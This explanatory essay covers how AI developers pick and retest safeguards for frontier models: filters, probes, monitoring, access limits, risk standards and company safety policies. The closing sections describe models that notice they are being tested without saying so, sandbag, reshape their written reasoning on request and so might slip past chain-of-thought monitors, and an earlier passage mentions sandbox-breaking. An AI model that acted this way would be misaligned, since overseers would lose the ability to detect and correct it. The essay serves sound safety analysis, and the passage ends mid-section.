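# How AI developers choose safety measures when the cheap ones do not scale

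## The choice developers face

AI developers use safeguards, or safety measures, to make harm from their models less likely or less severe. They often have to choose between safeguards in situations like this one. A company sells access to a chatbot and runs a small filter over every request to catch people who want help with a weapon. The filter adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, and people hired to attack it failed to get past it. Now a stronger model has finished training, and nobody knows whether the filter will work as well on this one. Launching on schedule with the old filter would cost the least, unless something goes wrong. The company could instead have a second large model check every conversation, which would be expensive, or vet its customers one at a time, which would be slow. It could also hold the new model back for three months while a rival launches.

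Developers must choose safety measures for each new frontier model, that is, each new member of the most capable group of general-purpose models. Many now have a written policy for doing so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to produce, found that 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of the policies cover the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. Many of the commitments take an if-then form. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The policies often don't specify which safeguards, so a developer can know that a new model needs more protection and still have to choose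 the measures. As the report summarizes them, Amazon's policy calls for "appropriate risk mitigation measures" and Microsoft's for further review and mitigations.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Developers can build some safeguards into the model itself by training it to refuse harmful requests, either with examples of refusals or by rewarding the answers that human or AI graders prefer. Once training ends, a refusal costs no more to produce than any other answer. But refusals are fairly easy to get around. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that rewording a request or splitting it into steps can be enough, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes remove the refusals altogether. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But vaccine research draws on some of the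 same biology that could be misused, and a model without any of that knowledge would be much less useful to scientists.

A classifier is a model that reads requests or answers and flags those likely to be harmful. The most expensive kind to run is usually a general-purpose language model with a written instruction to look for harm. A model trained only to detect harm tends to cost less and add less delay. An activation probe is the cheapest kind. It is a very small classifier that reads the internal signals a model already computes, so running it costs almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the main model, though this is often quick.

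When a model works as an agent, running code and using tools for hours, steps that each look harmless may together cause harm, so developers monitor the whole run. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, and action monitoring checks the commands it runs and the systems it contacts.

Isolation limits what a model can reach. Running an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, makes it much harder for the agent to attack an outside system, even if other safeguards have failed. It also prevents the agent from doing any job that needs that system. Security measures accompany isolation, including protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

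Developers can also limit who has access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations that want to use Mythos for work in those fields must apply.

Developers can also delay training or launch until other safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. They can go further and withhold a finished model from general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

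### What safeguards cost

Writers on AI safety use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the tax need not be in money, and that the higher it is, the stronger the incentive to skip it and proceed unsafely. Its extreme example is a rule that nobody may build anything better than the AI of 2010, which fails as a safety proposal because too many developers would refuse to follow it. A safety measure therefore has to be one that developers are willing to adopt, as well as a strong one.

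Of a safety measure's drawbacks, its use of computing power is the easiest to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). The overhead varies substantially between workloads, and it would presumably be higher if probes that use little compute did not decide when to run the more demanding checks.

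Blocked work is harder to find in the accounts. A false positive is a harmless request or action that a safeguard flags or blocks, and cautious tuning produces more of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that hand requests on certain topics, including some harmless ones, to a weaker model. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model, so a biologist would have run into the safeguard far more often than a novelist. Engineering can reduce these blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the older ones.

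Staff spend time building safeguards and then responding to them. OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responding can therefore take staff time and delay research at once. After a security incident in 2026, the company reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and it reported substantial engineering work, great cost and delays to its research.

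Executives presumably fear losing revenue and competitive position most, and these losses are the hardest to estimate because they depend on what rivals do. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the usual objection that expensive safety measures do not survive the market because a laboratory that pays a large safety tax loses business to one that does not. The essay argues that this assumes a tax on every action, when a developer could confine the expensive measures to the small share of tasks that could end in catastrophe. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a common way of thinking about the whole problem. A developer has only limited willingness or ability to give up usefulness for safety, and within that limit it chooses the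 measures that provide the most safety for the usefulness lost. The post also warns that developers do not necessarily choose this way. A company might reject a good tradeoff because it is awkward to organise, or accept a poor one because a customer asked for it.

A safety measure that is cheap to run can still lose the developer revenue or burden its customers. Withholding a model takes no computing power but forgoes nearly all the revenue from that model. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but a badly tuned one can drive away paying customers. Anthropic's rule that it will keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, to look for complex attacks, probably adds little to its computing bill, but business customers give up some privacy. Extra computing shows up in the developer's own budget, whereas a false positive first affects a user, who may leave without complaining. A company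 that watches only its computing bill will therefore tend to favour blunt filters over careful ones.

### Four ways a cheap measure fails to scale

A cheap measure can become less effective as the model improves. For example, a small monitor that reads an agent's code might catch nine out of ten attempts to hide a back door, but only four out of ten when the next agent writes subtler code. A measure can also become inadequate while its catch rate holds steady, because the attempts it misses are now more dangerous. Both concerns are relevant to the narrow filter for bioweapons questions that Anthropic had long used. By June 2026 the company was no longer certain that the filter was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks and partly because well-resourced attackers might try to use them.

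The cost of a safety measure can grow with traffic. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, a classifier flags one in a thousand, and a human reviewer can read a hundred flagged conversations in a shift. The service needs ten reviewers. At 200 million conversations a day it needs 2,000, all trained to recognise dangerous chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum notes that manual review is slow and hard to scale, and that a language model that checks inputs uses more computing power as the number of inputs grows. Developers can expand automated checks more easily than they can hire skilled reviewers at short notice. Paying customers bring revenue along with their traffic, so a check that uses a fixed share of computing power can take a fixed share of revenue.

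A measure may also cover only part of the use. A company might put an excellent weapons filter on its chat application, then start selling the same model to programmers through a separate channel where the filter does not run. Two years later, most requests might arrive through that second channel. Large developers have had similar gaps. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training and inference run that used tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months. Testing these measures only where they ran would have missed both gaps.

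Finally, the tests used to justify a safety measure can become too easy to show how much newer models differ in ability. Suppose a developer judged light monitoring sufficient because last year's model solved 20 of 50 hacking tasks. If this year's model solves 49 and its successor solves 50, the scores don't show whether the successor is slightly or vastly better. Researchers call such a test saturated. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examines a real case in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, so the company based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

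Tests can also lose their value because models recognise them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Help Net Security notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 showed suspicions of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In such cases the safeguard may still work as well as before, but the developer no longer has grounds for thinking that it does.

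A developer benefits from knowing which of these problems it has, because the remedies differ greatly in price. A gap in coverage may need only the same cheap filter in one more place. A saturated test needs to be replaced with a harder one, which takes expert time but need not slow the product down. Growing traffic calls for a less expensive check or a more selective one. Only a loss of strength points directly to a stronger safeguard, which will probably cost more, and a company that buys one to solve a coverage problem may still have the gap.

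### Replacing, adding and falling back

A developer that decides to change its safeguards can replace one or add one. Substitution means removing a safeguard, or no longer depending on it, and relying on another instead. With Mythos, for example, vetting does part of the job for approved users that classifiers do for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer restrictions on access. Substitution can lower the total cost, but it also removes whatever protection the old safeguard gave, including protection that nobody had thought to measure.

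Developers can add a new measure and keep the old one. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe this as defence in depth: if one layer fails, others may still prevent the harm. Each layer adds to the cost, and the benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons.

Some safety measures work well alongside others but are poor substitutes for them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which concerns a model with strong hacking abilities, says that the company's monitors "cannot replace good alignment", meaning a model trained to stay within its instructions. The number of unauthorised actions that get past a monitor depends on how often the model attempts them. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of unauthorised actions and the model performs ten million tasks a month. If the model attempts something unauthorised once in 100,000 tasks,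 it makes 100 attempts and five get through. If a worse-behaved model tries once in 1,000 tasks, it makes 10,000 attempts and 500 get through.

Those five, or 500, are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for all the safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' policies commonly require a test of the model's abilities before safeguards are added, and either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case afterwards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

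If a developer's everyday safeguards are not enough, it needs a backstop, a measure it relies on to prevent harm if the others fail. Delaying training, restricting access and withholding release can all be backstops. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's other measures are insufficient. Bengio and colleagues report that Meta's framework bars release of a model at its "high" risk level and stops development at "critical". Whether a measure is a backstop depends on how the developer uses it. Vetting customers is an everyday safeguard for a company that does it with every model, but a backstop for one that plans to start only if its filters fail.

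A backstop, such as delaying a launch, costs a developer almost nothing to write into a policy. Most of the cost comes when the developer uses it, with a finished model waiting and competitors selling theirs. A company that keeps its cheap filter because it can always delay the launch has postponed the expensive part of the decision until the time when delay costs most.

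## Deciding how much protection is enough

A developer that compares safeguards before deciding how much risk it will accept tends to find the cheapest one good enough. Suppose a company's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, and a second check would raise that to 99% but require a large sum and a month's delay. At the launch meeting, managers know what the second check would cost but can only guess how much harm it would prevent. Most managers could find a reason to accept 95%, and they could find a reason to accept 90% too. If the company had decided a year earlier to launch only at 98% or above, the filter would fall short, and the managers would instead discuss the least expensive way to gain three percentage points.

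Developers and safety regulators use four main kinds of standard, which can give opposite answers about the same measure.

### Four standards for one expensive check

In a hypothetical case with more precise numbers than any real developer has, a new model protected only by a cheap filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that would cost society $100 billion. The expected harm is therefore $100 million a year. Using a second large model to check every conversation would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm to $20 million a year, but it would cost $200 million a year.

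A fixed limit on absolute risk applies to the total risk from the model, regardless of what safeguards cost or what rivals do. If the limit is 1 in 2,000, the company must buy the check, find another way to meet the limit, or withhold the model. The filter alone meets a limit of 1 in 500, so the company has no duty to add another safeguard, even one that is nearly free.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, so a limit on marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a world with no such models, nearly all of the 1 in 1,000 risk is marginal. But if a rival already sells an equally capable model with no filter, many of the people the second check would stop could use that model instead, and the check might remove very little risk. The $200 million then looks wasted, even though the company's own model is as dangerous as it would be without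 the rival.

A company can also weigh benefits against risks. If the model brings society $5 billion of benefits a year, an expected harm of $100 million is easy to justify, and the company can launch with the filter alone. The check isn't worth adding by this standard, since it costs $200 million and prevents $80 million of harm. But the standard can justify a lot of avoidable risk when a model is very useful. The customers and shareholders who benefit also may not be the people who would be harmed.

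British safety law uses a stricter test. Employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The second check costs two and a half times the harm it prevents, which is arguably not grossly disproportionate, so the company would probably have to buy it even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

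### As low as reasonably practicable

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, Edwards v National Coal Board. A miner died when the side of an underground roadway gave way at a place without supports. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much, but the court replied that only some needed it. Lord Justice Asquith described the test as weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The employer escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

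According to the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The regulator has no formula for the cases in between, though at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s it suggested that costs could run to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and two to ten times for risks to the public, with the higher figure for the higher risks. A company cannot use a shortage of money as a defence. In most ordinary cases, inspectors check whether the employer follows established good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits.

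The Executive also sets outer limits. Its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as generally intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The "reasonably practicable" test applies mainly between those limits. Using both standards avoids the main weakness of each, because the ceiling stops a company from keeping a very large risk on the grounds that reducing it would cost too much, and the test requires the company to keep reducing risk below the ceiling.

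Applied to AI, the rule would all but require nearly free safeguards, such as activation probes, wherever they removed some real risk, and a company that wanted to skip an expensive safeguard would bear the burden of proof. The Coal Board's argument closely resembles the complaint that a strong monitor costs too much to run on all traffic, and the court's reply suggests running it where the danger is. The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to mines, because inspectors have little settled good practice to refer to and a company cannot show that a cost is disproportionate without some estimate of the risk removed.

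### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two capability thresholds: High, for a model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical, for one that opens a new route with no ready precedent.

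| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
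| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI will not release a model with High capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A model with Critical capabilities also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what protection would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard is easier than building one that works, so the halt could end quite early, but OpenAI would still have to protect the model during development.

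An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers the model's capabilities, how harm could happen, the evidence about the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Staff choose a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness, set a threshold for it, and then assess the residual risk. The framework gives no figure for the threshold or the residual risk. Counting other companies' models brings marginal risk into the judgment, even though "sufficiently minimize" sounds like an absolute limit. The group also tries to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive measures that are sufficient. Under that rule, an expensive measure becomes necessary only when cheaper ones are not enough, so the decision depends heavily on what "enough" means.

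In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. It confirmed the Critical designation in September. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite of the framework was under way. The April 2025 version was still the reference in late October, when Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) described another model at that level. OpenAI deserves credit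 for acting on a suspicion, but it was a bad time to work out what Critical-level protection required, because the company already had a model that needed it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at half the price of its predecessor, with the protections built for Astra. A Critical rating therefore does not keep a model off the market. The rating also does not reflect how many people use the model, because the thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI's rules call for a new assessment when deployment conditions change enough to make the old one inapplicable, and the residual-risk assessment should account for extra traffic.

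### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Until February 2026, Anthropic stated its policy in absolute terms. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic also committed in the original policy to pausing if it could not put adequate measures in place in time.

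The current version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because the total danger depends on what every developer does. Under the recommendations, a developer must make a "strong argument" for safety, which has to cover more as models improve. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons, the argument must also hold for well-funded teams. Once AI can do the work of whole research teams, it must also hold for state-backed users and for insiders up to the chief executive. Separate arguments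 cover sabotage by the model.

This standard specifies an outcome and lets the developer choose how to reach it, so a cheap filter is acceptable if the argument for it is strong. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to judge. "Significantly more likely" is also a comparison, and the policy sets no number for it. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023, while OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biology. A fixed past year is a better baseline than today's market because it does not become more permissive each time a rival releases something dangerous.

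Anthropic's own plans are weaker than its recommendations for the industry in at least one place. For known weapons, it promises to maintain or improve a package of protections called ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, and it expects to meet the industry recommendation. For new weapons, it promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 across more kinds of use, but it recommends stronger protections for the industry. Under that recommendation, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably, and security should be roughly at level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic could keep its own promise without strengthening its filters, even if its models became much more dangerous.

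Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that analyses the absolute risk remaining from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company must also discuss whether it meets its recommended standards where they apply, but it does not have to meet them before going ahead, except in certain situations that depend on competitors. The decision therefore depends mostly on weighing benefits against risks, and if the benefits are large enough, Anthropic can go ahead without a costly safeguard that the "strong argument" test would require.

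### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind bases its policy on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, begins by identifying risks and assessing inherent risk, which usually means the risk before safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes handling risks in proportion to their severity and making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". This is closer to an absolute test than to a comparison with rivals, though proportionality also leaves room for judgement about how much protection a given risk deserves.

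In April 2026 Google DeepMind added an earlier stage, Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but before the model reaches a critical level. The update also raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. An earlier stage makes sense for a company that prefers measures requiring few resources, because it can begin with modest protection and strengthen it in steps. Models just below the critical level also receive scrutiny.

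### Risk acceptance under the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to decide in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, is acceptable. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must also add a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the safeguards. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by strengthening safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

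The Code requires signatories to set a fixed limit but lets each company choose the level. A cautious company and a careless one could both formally comply, although each would have to justify its choice.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public account of how it meets this Code and a Californian law. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the new document's top two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons largely repeat that framework's High and Critical thresholds. Its rule about residual risk is firmer, however. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until additional measures have sufficiently reduced it. As a safety margin, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It also records why it considers a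 risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons might stop holding. That record could be very useful for a cheap safeguard. If a company wrote that its filter was enough only while the model could not plan a synthesis unaided, it would have to revisit the decision once a model could.

The level of "acceptable" risk is still unstated. The governance framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. By coincidence, the British guide of 2001 also uses a figure of 50 deaths, and proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of most systemic risks, but its framework does not specify what probability would be too high.

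### Relaxing safeguards when rivals lack them

Some policies allow a developer to weaken its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. In a GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of 13 companies and organisations. They found that at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of the references are slight. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models. Relative risk is much more central to Meta's policy, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model.

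OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

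The argument for such clauses is that if anyone can get the same help from a rival, a strict filter costs money and annoys customers without making the world much safer. A careful company with such a filter may also fall behind a careless one. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitive, but point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff.

Their main objection is that companies will find it very hard to know when the reasoning applies. A company must establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add no meaningful risk. It may have trouble assessing capabilities and safeguards even for its own models, and a rival may keep some safeguards secret. Commercial pressure would bias any errors toward relaxing safeguards.

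The last condition can also fail when the company is right about the rival. Attackers may not know about the more permissive model, or may find it hard to switch. Suppose 100 people a year want help with a weapon, and only 40 know that a rival's model will provide it. If a company weakens its filter so that it stops 70% of attempts instead of 99%, 18 of the other 60 people get help, up from fewer than one. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths. Accidents increase with the number of users exposed, whatever other companies do. For a model that might escape human control, a second risky developer could roughly double the chance of an incident.

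Williams and colleagues also warn that one company dropping its safeguards could set the standard for the rest of the industry, or that many small relaxations could add up over time without anyone noticing. Courts might also reject a company's defence that the harm would have happened without it. In some jurisdictions, each employer that exposed a worker to asbestos can be liable, even if the other employers' asbestos would have been enough to make the worker ill.

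OpenAI's conditions partly address this. A company that must stay more protective than the worst offender could still lower its safeguards almost to that offender's level. The condition about overall risk offers more protection, but it depends on the estimate that companies are least able to make. The clause could reasonably be used only in narrow cases, such as when a freely downloadable model already gives the same dangerous help to anyone who asks.

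Anthropic has since replaced the clause that Williams and colleagues examined. Under version 3.4, a highly capable model is one that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed. If all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying. This last commitment resembles the British use of good practice, because a rival's success is evidence that a measure is practicable.

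These promises do not cover a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, where the pressure to cut back on safety measures is likely to be greatest. In such a race, Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other developers already create. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

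### The missing number

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' policies and found that none stated how much residual risk was acceptable and none planned to quantify its risk estimates. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, but the views are the authors' own. They want each developer to publish its estimate of total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the residual risk it will accept, and how it arrived at each figure. They note that NASA frequently publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

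Collman and colleagues also object to policies that list known dangers and guard against each one. Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They argue that evidence of a risk below some stated percentage would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes the related complaint that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance OpenAI needed, which made the framework a weak commitment.

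All five policies that Collman and colleagues reviewed have since changed or may have been superseded in practice, and some of their criticism is out of date. For example, OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. But OpenAI and Anthropic still do not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe in their newer policies.

The usual reply is that nobody can yet calculate such a probability reliably. Williams and colleagues observe that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and that there is too little evidence to estimate their absolute risk with confidence. They note that comparisons between models can still be meaningful. Even the simpler question of whether a model has crossed a threshold is becoming difficult to answer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective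 than we would like". A published figure could also do harm if staff adjusted their analysis to justify the launch they wanted.

Collman and colleagues expected the objection that critics would dispute any number, but they think such disputes would be useful because a published guess can be corrected. They are right that a company can set a limit on a risk it cannot measure precisely. It can decide, for example, not to accept more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe. How it handles the uncertainty then matters more than the exact limit. Poor evidence favours the cheap safeguard if the company may launch unless someone proves the risk too high, but it favours the expensive one, or a delay, if the company must first show that the risk is low enough.

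A developer that cannot estimate the yearly chance of a bioweapon attack can still measure how many hours experts need to get past its filter, or how many of 1,000 staged attacks its monitor catches. OpenAI's process already includes an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard. If developers published these thresholds before testing a new model, outsiders could tell when the old filter no longer met its threshold.

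## Checking whether a cheap measure still works on a stronger model

Publishing a threshold for a safeguard helps only if someone retests the safeguard for each new model. A developer can state what the safeguard should guarantee, identify the model property this depends on, and decide which test result would end its reliance on the safeguard. It can then test that property whenever a new model arrives.

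Naming the property a safeguard depends on is the easiest step to skip, because nobody has a reason to ask why a safeguard works while it is working. A filter that reads only the user's messages depends on dangerous requests looking dangerous. An activation probe depends on the new model representing harmful content internally much as the old one did, and a probe that works on short messages may fail on long ones. Human review of an agent's code depends on the agent writing code that a reviewer can follow. A developer can leave any of these measures unchanged and still lose the protection, because the new model differs in the respect the measure depended on.

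Developers should set a numerical threshold for when to stop relying on a measure, and run a large enough test to tell whether the measure meets it. Suppose a developer decides to stop relying on any monitor that catches fewer than 90% of staged attacks. If the monitor catches 93 out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%, so it may be below the threshold. If it catches 1,860 out of 2,000, the range narrows to about 92% to 94%, and the developer can keep it with some confidence. Choosing the threshold after the test is risky even for honest people, because somebody will usually find a flaw, sometimes a real one, in a test that a nearly finished model has just failed.

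### What chain-of-thought monitoring depends on

Chain-of-thought monitoring takes little extra work because the monitor only has to read reasoning the model has already written. The reasoning can also reveal things that actions don't. If a model does poor work on safety research, the work looks much the same whether the model lacked the ability or held back on purpose, but the reasoning may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

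A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is guaranteed to see harmful intentions only while that reasoning stays readable and honest. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, does not rely on that guarantee, because Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. It relies on the narrower claim that when a task is too hard for the model to do without working through it step by step, the steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them. Smuggling a model's weights out of a company would take a good deal of planning and should leave traces, but doing slightly worse work than the model is capable of takes hardly any planning and may leave none.

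To test this narrower claim, developers can measure how much a model can do without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Anthropic also looked for hidden codes by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so at least in mathematics it was not storing useful information in the exact wording. However, some of what affects a model's behaviour never appears in its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, tools for examining the model's internal signals showed that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not mention this in its reasoning.

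### The decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains the most detailed public test of whether this safeguard still worked after a change of model. For one set of tasks, OpenAI told each model how to write its reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters, and checked whether it complied. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was asked which official had the nickname "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

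Following a harmless instruction about style is very different from hiding a plan. OpenAI still treats the result as an early warning, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to change it to avoid a monitor.

OpenAI also measured monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what a model did. Most of the tests come from a paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues. *Monitoring Monitorability* warned that monitorability might not survive new training methods or even continued scaling. In each test, the model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches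 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

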